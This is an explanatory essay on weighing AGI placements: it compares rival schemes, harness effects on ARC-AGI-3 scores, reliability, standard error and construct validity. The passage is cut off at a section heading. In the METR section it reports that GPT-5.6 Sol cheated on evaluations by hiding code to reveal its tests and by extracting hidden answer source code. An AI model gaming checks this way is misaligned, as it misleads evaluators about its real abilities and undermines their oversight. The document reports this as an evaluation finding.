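# How much weight to give a single AGI-level placement in forecasts, regulation and contracts

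## AGI levels, rival schemes and what it means to give a verdict weight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the range of mental work that people can, rather than one job such as chess or translation. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. For years the phrase was used mainly by a small group of researchers who thought their field had lost its ambition, but AI companies now use it in their mission statements.

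The meaning of "AGI" has changed over time. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. The disagreement is partly due to people confusing how broad a system's abilities are with how good it is at each of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares most about breadth, so he dates AGI to the arrival of those models. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to learn from the whole internet first.

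Researchers and companies have published definitions, scales and scoring methods for AGI. Each of these is a scheme, and its verdict on one system is a placement, such as "Level 1", "57%", "AGI" or "not AGI". A placement given as a single label or number is a headline level. A capability profile is a set of scores for separate abilities, not combined into a total.

Placements of the same system often differ. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president said he personally thought "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI, even though the model had come close to a perfect score in one version of ARC Prize's own test. Much of this kind of disagreement arises because schemes count different things as achievements.

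### What each scheme counts

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Level 0 is no AI. Level 1, Emerging, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The higher levels are Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). For English writing, skilled adults are those who are literate and fluent in English. A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, although they judged the same systems Competent at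 short essays and simple coding.

Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) for assigning their AGI levels. They also hesitate to fix the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Anyone who announces "Level 3" has therefore chosen both the tasks and the pass mark. Denying a level is easier, since an evaluator only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

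"Levels of AGI" also applies its levels to other people's definitions. It places the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging. It places Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at Competent, and OpenAI's closer to Virtuoso. So two people who both say "AGI" may mean things three levels apart, before either has looked at any evidence.

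*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and scores systems against that standard as a percentage. The score covers ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test data: mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, speed, visual processing, auditory processing, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, and two for long-term memory (storage and retrieval). Each domain is worth 10 points, and 100% means AGI. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, and a different way of averaging would give a different total.

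GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what has been learned. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models.

The percentage score in "A Definition of AGI" is less mechanical than it looks. The paper describes tasks and leaves testers to use the best tests available at the time, by hand if necessary, so two careful testers could reach different totals. "A Definition of AGI" says it measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and it does not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

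ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks and prize competitions, thinks counting skills is a mistake. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans". Its co-founder François Chollet argues that with unlimited training data, a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task, so a high score may reflect the developer's spending without showing how well the system handles other tasks. He thinks a system should be judged by how little experience and prior knowledge it needs to learn something new.

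*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the foundation's current test, a set of small turn-based games on a colored grid. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI earns (h/a)² for that level, with h/a capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so the first, a tutorial, contributes a fifteenth of the game's score. A second cap stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others. The final score is the average over all games.

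The foundation says humans "can solve 100%" of these games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The 100% therefore describes the collection of games, and a typical person might well fail some of them.

Failure on ARC Prize's test also counts against a system, because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games. But it said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, while the definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire.

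OpenAI's Charter gives the shortest definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI set no test or score for this and appointed nobody to judge it. The definition also leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, hours worked or wages paid, and whether "humans" means the average worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues like its focus on what a system can do, but they point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also say that defining AGI by economic value suggests a system must be deployed and earning money to count, when law or caution could keep a capable system out of use. ARC Prize calls a close paraphrase of the definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

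OpenAI's wording also varies. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a different and probably vaguer standard. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's AGI mission without defining AGI.

The most recent of the five schemes also comes from Google DeepMind, and Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both it and the 2023 ladder. Burnell and colleagues replace the headline level with a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator gives the AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculates the percentage of people the system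 beats in each faculty.

The authors think a system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would still need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. The example profiles in their paper are hypothetical because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and metacognition. The authors criticize earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and for weak comparisons with actual people.

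| Scheme | What earns credit | Which humans set the bar | Form of the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Performance across most cognitive tasks | Adults who have the skill in question | A level from 0 to 5 |
| Ten-domain score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Tasks passed in ten equally weighted domains | A well-educated adult | A percentage; 100% is AGI |
| ARC Prize | Learning something new in few steps | On ARC-AGI-3, a middling performer among those who finished the level | A test score, which does not by itself establish AGI |
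| OpenAI Charter | Outperforming people at paid work | Unspecified | AGI or not AGI |
| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Standing on each of ten faculties | A representative sample of adults with at least secondary education | A profile of ten percentiles |

The same system can get a different verdict depending on the third column. For example, most adults cannot program, so a model that writes simple working code beats the median adult with a secondary education. Whether it beats the median programmer is a much harder question, and only that question would count under the 2023 ladder.

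### Two true verdicts on GPT-5.4

OpenAI released its model GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, it matched or beat industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, a test of realistic office tasks, such as making spreadsheets, sales presentations and schedules for an urgent-care clinic, drawn from 44 occupations. The same month, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-5.4 at 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3.

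Under the five-level scoring rule, a system could reach that second figure, 0.20%, by finishing the tutorial level at human speed in two of the test set's 55 games and completing no other levels.

GPT-5.4's results on GDPval and ARC-AGI-3 are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different abilities. A GDPval task comes with a clear description of what to produce, in a format that office workers have used for decades. An ARC-AGI-3 game comes with no such description, and its designers deliberately avoided anything a player might have seen before. GPT-5.4 was very good at well-specified work of a familiar kind and very bad at figuring out a strange little world unaided. The results conflict only when someone summarizes each as a claim about human-level performance, such as "AI now performs at the level of professionals" for GDPval and "AI is nowhere near human level" for ARC-AGI-3.

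The two results are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran GDPval at a higher reasoning setting than the foundation used for the games. That difference probably explains little of the gap, since every leading model the foundation listed at launch scored 0.50% or less, including one at its maximum setting. More importantly, GDPval does not supply the test that the Charter lacks. It covers only well-specified knowledge work, and the 83.0% counts ties as well as wins, so it falls well short of showing that a highly autonomous system outperforms people at most paid work.

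The low score was also soon out of date. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Yet even tests from one organization, based on one definition of intelligence, could still give opposite impressions of the same model. On the same page, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, had 96.5% on ARC Prize's first test, which uses static puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

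### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists use the term "construct" for something a test is supposed to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or general intelligence. We can only infer it from what we do observe, such as answers to questions or moves in a game. GDPval and ARC-AGI-3 are meant to measure different constructs.

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it, with changes that shouldn't matter, gives the same result. AI systems are hard to measure reliably because their output is partly random. Burnell and colleagues warn that one system given the same task several times can produce wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps. If a model scores 71% on Monday and 58% on Thursday, whether it meets a 65% threshold depends on which day it was tested.

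Validity is how well a result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A written driving test can be highly reliable, with the same candidate scoring 48 out of 50 every time, and still be a poor guide to whether that candidate can reverse a truck into a loading bay. The same score is fine as evidence that the candidate knows road signs, so a test's validity depends on what the score is used for.

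A reliable score can also lose its validity without any visible change. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, which store each color as a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the correct code for green, 3, in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. A high score might then reflect practice on near-identical puzzles rather than the ability to reason about new ones, which the test was meant to measure. Running the test again would not reveal the problem, because the model would do well again.

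### Weight belongs to a claim

A verdict's evidential weight is how much it should change the probability of a stated claim. If a careful person would give the claim the same probability with or without the verdict, the verdict has no weight for that claim, however much work went into it.

Suppose a model has just received a very high score on ARC-AGI-3. A games studio wants to know whether the model can play through an unreleased puzzle game that has no manual, and a hospital wants to know whether it can handle discharge paperwork for a month without a clerk. Before the score, each puts the chance at 30%. Afterwards, the studio might reasonably go to 85% and the hospital to 35%. (These numbers are invented.) The verdict and its reliability are the same in both cases, but the studio gives the verdict more weight because its question is closer to what the test measured.

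How much weight a verdict gets also depends on what a person already knows. If the studio had spent the previous week watching the model finish similar games, it would hardly change its expectations after seeing the official score.

It is hard to weigh evidence for the claim that a system has reached AGI until somebody names a scheme, because until then the claim isn't definite. Once they do, the placement comes close to settling the claim by definition. A system that really scores 100% on the ten-domain test is an AGI in the sense of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the remaining doubts concern whether the testers did the job properly. But the hospital learns very little from this, because any conclusion about discharge paperwork needs a separate argument, and most of the uncertainty is usually in that argument.

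### Three people who hold the same verdict

A forecaster wants to know whether firms will hire fewer junior accountants by 2028, for example, or whether an AI system will run a laboratory unaided within two years. Forecasters have the easiest task in one respect, because they can use weak evidence. A placement from a doubtful scheme may justify changing a probability by two percentage points, and a forecaster can change it by exactly that much. Explaining how the placement relates to the outcome is the hard part.

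A regulator has to decide whether to impose a duty, such as outside testing before release, and partial confidence does not naturally translate into a partial duty. The regulator can err either way, by missing a dangerous system or by burdening a harmless one. Morris and colleagues had regulators in mind when they wrote their AGI levels, and they attach expected risks to them, with large-scale job displacement around Expert and the most extreme dangers at Virtuoso and above. They also point out that a system could be dangerous if it becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning. Such a system might be placed at a low level, because placement depends on performance on most tasks and the danger comes from one, which is a reason not to infer risk from the level alone.

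A party to a contract needs to know whether a right has been triggered. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, tied some of their contractual rights to AGI. The weight of a placement then depends on what the parties agreed to count as AGI and who gets to decide. If the contract names a scheme, a placement under it may be decisive even if it is scientifically poor, and a placement under another scheme may have no effect even if it impresses every researcher in the field.

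In its Charter, OpenAI promises, though not by contract, to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first and shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". This trigger makes the commitment depend on a forecast, so placing an existing system at an AGI level could not settle whether it had been met. A laboratory that wanted OpenAI to keep the promise would first have to agree with OpenAI about what AGI is, and then about the probability of building it within two years.

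## Checking what was tested and whether the result would repeat

Anyone who wants to rely on a placement should first find out how it came about. Six questions cover most of this:

- Which system did the testers run, and in what harness? (The harness is the software around a model during a test. It sets the model's tools, its memory and what it carries from one step to the next.)
- Which tasks did they use, and could the model have seen them before?
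- Which people set the human standard?
- Who ran the test and scored it?
- Who gains from the verdict?
- Who may change the rules, and can they do so after seeing a result?

If nobody has published an answer to one of these questions, that is a reason to rely less on the placement, though it could still be right.

### An audit of AGI definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asks similar questions about definitions of AGI to find out whether one could support a public ruling, which would require independent evaluators to agree on whether a system had met the definition. The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, then grades one example from each family on five criteria.

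| Family (example graded) | Has a usable test | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear human standard | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Ladder of levels (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
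| Psychometric parity (the ten-domain score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-2) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, which rejects any single threshold for AGI, gets a "low" for a usable test and no other grades. Aguilera Briones gives no totals because they would hide the disagreements the table is meant to show.

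The framework also records who wrote each definition, who benefits, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the rule. It does not grade these entries, since a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it. On the Charter, Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI has financial reasons to want AGI declared, because of fundraising, and to want the declaration delayed, because of regulation and contracts, and that nobody has the job of certifying AGI.

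Aguilera Briones then applies the framework to the common argument that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many individual cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified only under the task-performance family of definitions. The systems rated Emerging on the ladder, did not qualify as AGI under the psychometric and learning-efficiency families, and could not be judged under the economic family without evidence about jobs. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". A task-performance definition requires a system to beat that adult only on the chosen tasks, while the ten-domain score requires it to match the adult in every domain, including long-term memory, where the systems failed.

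The learning-efficiency part of this result is out of date. It relied on a best score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

The grades are also one person's opinion. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and says that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. They might disagree about the ten-domain score, which gets "high" for a usable test because it draws on standardized human tests. But testers choose the tests themselves, and the framework's rules give a "partial" when a procedure leaves important details open, so a second rater could defend either grade.

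### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published its own ARC-AGI-3 results the same day. It used the "semi-private" games, which it does not publish but which outside companies' models encounter during testing. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which uses features of OpenAI's own interface. ARC Prize broke the scores and costs down by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts (costs here are rounded to the nearest $100):

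| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the standard harness, more thinking raised the score a lot and also lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, more thinking made hardly any difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and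 writes) and were about 3.66 times as fast.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of Sol's trouble to two features of the harness ARC Prize was using. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, so Sol began to lose its record of the moves too.

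OpenAI's fix kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

Astra's two harnesses differ in much the same way. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. So memory is probably the main cause of the gap. The 96.7% is slightly hard to explain this way, because a model with its reasoning switched off should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may matter more than OpenAI's explanation suggests. OpenAI got its 38.3% for Sol using both settings together, so the contribution of each can't be determined from that score.

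A harness can do more than preserve memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan its moves. They report a score of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Sol has therefore scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same set of games with no change to the model.

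### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes scores comparable. Every model gets the same plain interface, with no settings from its own provider, so differences in scores should come from the models. One could add that deciding what to write down is a skill, so if a model keeps poor notes and gets lost, its low score reflects a real weakness.

OpenAI replies that this is not how people use its models. It trains them to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex run them that way. Testing models through the same interface can also put one company's model at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

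François Chollet grants OpenAI most of what it wanted. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every paying developer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admits that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, which he accepts if testers report the settings and the cost. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now allow results from either harness. Chollet's rule permits OpenAI's two settings but excludes a harness designed around these games, as Schema appears to be.

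The adapter score is the better guide to what a customer would get from Astra. It is probably also the fairer comparison with people, who kept their memories between moves. The standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, though it may favor whichever model copes best with an unfamiliar interface.

The choice of harness can change which company ranks first. Faisal reports that in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% on the standard harness. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but that score presumably comes from an adapter run. If so, OpenAI leads Anthropic by about two points with adapters but trails it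 by about eleven on the standard harness.

People also mix the two kinds of score without noticing. Constantin points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, had made the same mistake. With both models on the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

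The human standard also needs checking. ARC Prize says Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, which makes it sound far better than an ordinary player. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games. If people did about as well on the semi-private games, even Astra's standard score would beat the average tester. But a reader who took 100% to mean typical human performance would conclude that Astra fell well short of it.

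### Announcements that name no test

At the end of the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said soon afterwards that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

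Most of the six questions therefore have no answer for these two statements. The question of who gains is easy to answer, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips such models run on. Brockman has presumably seen more of the model than the public, so his opinion deserves some weight. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it rests on private evidence and how much on a loose definition of AGI.

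ARC Prize has interests too, since it wants people to take its tests seriously and is already developing the next one. But calling Astra AGI would have brought its benchmark a lot of attention, which makes its refusal more believable.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, tried to supply the missing standard. It compared Astra's results in a table with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, starting with Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a person. The Society says that no generally accepted test for AGI exists and that some of the proposed abilities remain untested in Astra. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to produce something its designers cannot account for, the table uses evidence from Astra's predecessors, earlier GPT models, so those entries are of little help in judging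 what changed in September.

An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Astra helped to formalize and verify the proof. Readers could similarly be confused here and credit Astra with finding it, because OpenAI disclosed the proof within days of the AGI statements.

The tests that OpenAI did run on Astra gave very uneven results. The company reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (extremely hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who quoted only one of these scores could make Astra look close to perfect or less than half competent. According to Constantin, OpenAI also changed five of its published metrics after the launch, so anyone quoting one needs to record the date.

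Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, answered Huang by pointing to a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. It has ten very different tasks, and they said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. People can argue about the choice of tasks, but Marcus and Brundage set the pass mark before Astra existed.

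### What METR's time horizons add

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, defines a model's time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task the model should complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to the model's results on more than a hundred software tasks, then reads off the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

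Because success rates fall as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. A model might have a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two (invented figures), so it could accurately be called either a ten-hour or a two-hour model. A company that can cheaply check and redo failed work may care about the longer figure, while one that needs the first attempt to be right may find even the 80% horizon too generous. METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone given a time horizon for Astra should ask which success rate it uses and whether it exceeds 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

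METR runs each task six times, which shows how far a result repeats. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Running the same tasks again would therefore change the total only modestly, but replacing them with new tasks of similar length could change it much more, depending on how many happened to be ones that GPT-5 could always do.

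Scoring can require judgment even when a computer marks the answers. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR says its estimate of Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Counting a cheated success as a failure may be right for someone who wants honest work done, but it can hide how resourceful the model is.

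The terms of the evaluation also matter. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR stated this at the top of the page, so readers can allow for it, but they cannot see what, if anything, OpenAI asked METR to leave out.

### Measurement error near a cut score

A cut score is the score at which a scheme moves a system from one level to the next. When a system lands close to one, even small random errors can change its level. Psychologists describe the typical size of such errors with the standard error of measurement:

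standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary among the test-takers. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in scores (the SD squared) that reflects real differences between test-takers. The error is zero when reliability is 1 and equals the SD when reliability is 0, because the scores are then pure noise.

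Suppose an invented scheme has a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.84. Its standard error is then 15 × √(1 − 0.84) = 6 points. A score of 80 or above counts as "Expert", and a new model scores 86.

The model's "true score" is the average it would get over a very large number of equivalent tests. The observed 86 is one standard error above the cut. If errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve and nothing else is known about the model, there is about an 84% chance that its true score is at least 80, and about a 16% chance that the scheme has placed it too high. (The match between 84% and the reliability of 0.84 is a coincidence.) If the observed score were 80, each chance would be 50%. A regulator who wanted to be 95% sure would need an observed score of about 90.

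Other knowledge about the model can change these odds. Suppose comparable models average 70 on the same test. A score of 86 is then more likely to include some good luck, and the best estimate of the true score moves toward the average, to 0.84 × 86 + 0.16 × 70 = 83.4. The uncertainty around this estimate is 15 × √(0.84 × 0.16), or about 5.5 points. The chance that the model's true score is above 80 drops to about 73%.

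Averaging four independent runs also helps, because it cuts the error from 6 points to 3. An average of 86 would then put the chance at about 98%. But the tester has to include all four results. With an error of 6 points, running a test twice and reporting only the better score adds about 3.4 points on average, even if the model is no better. Zeng and colleagues did something similar with Schema. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the higher score. They disclosed this, but their totals are not what a single attempt would produce.

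Reliability depends on who takes the test. If the error stays at 6 points but the test-takers are all leading models with similar abilities, so that their scores have an SD of only 8, reliability falls to about 0.44, even though the test is no worse. For a single AI system, it is often simpler to run the test many times and see how much the scores vary. Astra's results at different effort settings can't replace these reruns, because each setting changes the system a little. With the adapter, "high" beat "max" by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

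More runs would not close the gap between Astra's 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. If ARC Prize ran each harness a hundred times, it would probably get two very precise averages that were still far apart. With a cut score of 80%, Astra would fail in one harness and pass in the other, and the standard error would not help decide which result to use. Whoever sets the cut score also has to choose the harness, preferably before seeing any results.

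### Agreement between raters

If a person assigns the scores, another source of error is that someone else might have assigned different ones. To measure this, two or more raters score the same material without seeing each other's answers. How closely they agree shows how much a placement depends on the rater. Their disagreements are often more useful, because they show which rules in the scheme are vague.

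Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is, since two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Aguilera Briones's table has 25 grades for the five families: 8 high, 13 partial and 4 low. If a hypothetical second rater also gave 8 highs, 13 partials and 4 lows, and agreed with the first on 18 of the 25 grades (72%), chance alone would produce about 40% agreement (0.32² + 0.52² + 0.16²). Kappa would then be (0.72 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.53. That would be moderate agreement, too little to justify treating any single grade in the table as settled.

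Agreement between judges matters most for schemes with a pass mark. Suppose judges mark a system on the ten tasks of the Marcus and Brundage test, and each judgment has a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten judgments are right is about 60%. If the system truly passes exactly eight tasks, the pass mark, wrongly failing it on one of them could change the overall result from a pass to a fail. A second judge would at least show which tasks were in dispute.

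Aguilera Briones has written decision rules so that others can run a test of this kind on the framework, but has not run one. No AGI scheme appears to have published an agreement figure for its placements. Morris and colleagues assigned their levels themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 with their own tasks. METR comes closer to good practice because several human reviewers check the runs it flags for possible cheating. Publishing how often those reviewers disagree would help readers judge a result like Sol's, which depends heavily on what counts as cheating.

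Two people given the same recording of an ARC-AGI-3 game would calculate the same score, because software counts the moves and applies the formula. They could still disagree about whether the model should have been allowed to remember its previous move.

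## Testing whether rival schemes measure the same thing

Two schemes can pass the checks so far, with published methods and scores that barely change when each test is repeated, and still measure different things. One might test reasoning with logic puzzles and the other with planning a project, and readers could miss the difference because both results are called "reasoning" scores.

Reasoning is a construct, so nobody can check a reasoning score against it directly. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends an indirect check that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. Researchers write down how the construct should relate to other constructs and to behavior, then see whether test scores follow that pattern. For example, if theory says that good reasoners tend to have good working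 memory, scores on a reasoning test should rise with scores on a memory test. Cronbach and Meehl called these expected relations a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and on their account the evidence for this is that its scores fit the network.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way to organize such evidence. Researchers measure several constructs ("traits"), each with the same set of methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

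### A small invented matrix

Suppose testers give a large number of AI models four tests, two of reasoning and two of social understanding. In each pair, one test is multiple choice and the other asks for written answers, which an AI model grades. A correlation of +1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no such relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The numbers in the table are invented. Its diagonal shows each test's reliability.

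| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Social, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Social, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.90 | | | |
| Social, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.90 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | |
| Social, written | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Tests that share neither a construct nor a method correlate at 0.25, perhaps because some models are better at most things. The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.50, and so do the two social tests. This is moderate evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same construct agree. Random error doesn't explain why these correlations are only 0.50, since two tests this reliable would correlate at about 0.90 if they measured exactly the same thing.

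Discriminant validity requires measures of different constructs to agree less than measures of the same one. The tests meet this requirement when the methods differ, because measures of the same construct correlate at 0.50 and measures of different constructs at 0.25. But the written tests of reasoning and social understanding correlate at 0.60, so the written reasoning test correlates more strongly with a written test of a different construct than with the multiple-choice test of reasoning.

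That is a method effect. Compared with the 0.25 baseline, sharing a construct adds 0.25, sharing the multiple-choice format adds 0.20, and sharing the AI grader adds 0.35. Perhaps the grader gives higher marks to a certain writing style, so models that write that way score well on everything it grades. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, describe an observed result as the sum of a trait, a method and random error. Someone who saw only the written tests could not separate the trait from the method.

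For an AGI scheme, "method" includes the answer format, the grader, the harness and the people who set the human standard.

### What 56 benchmarks have in common

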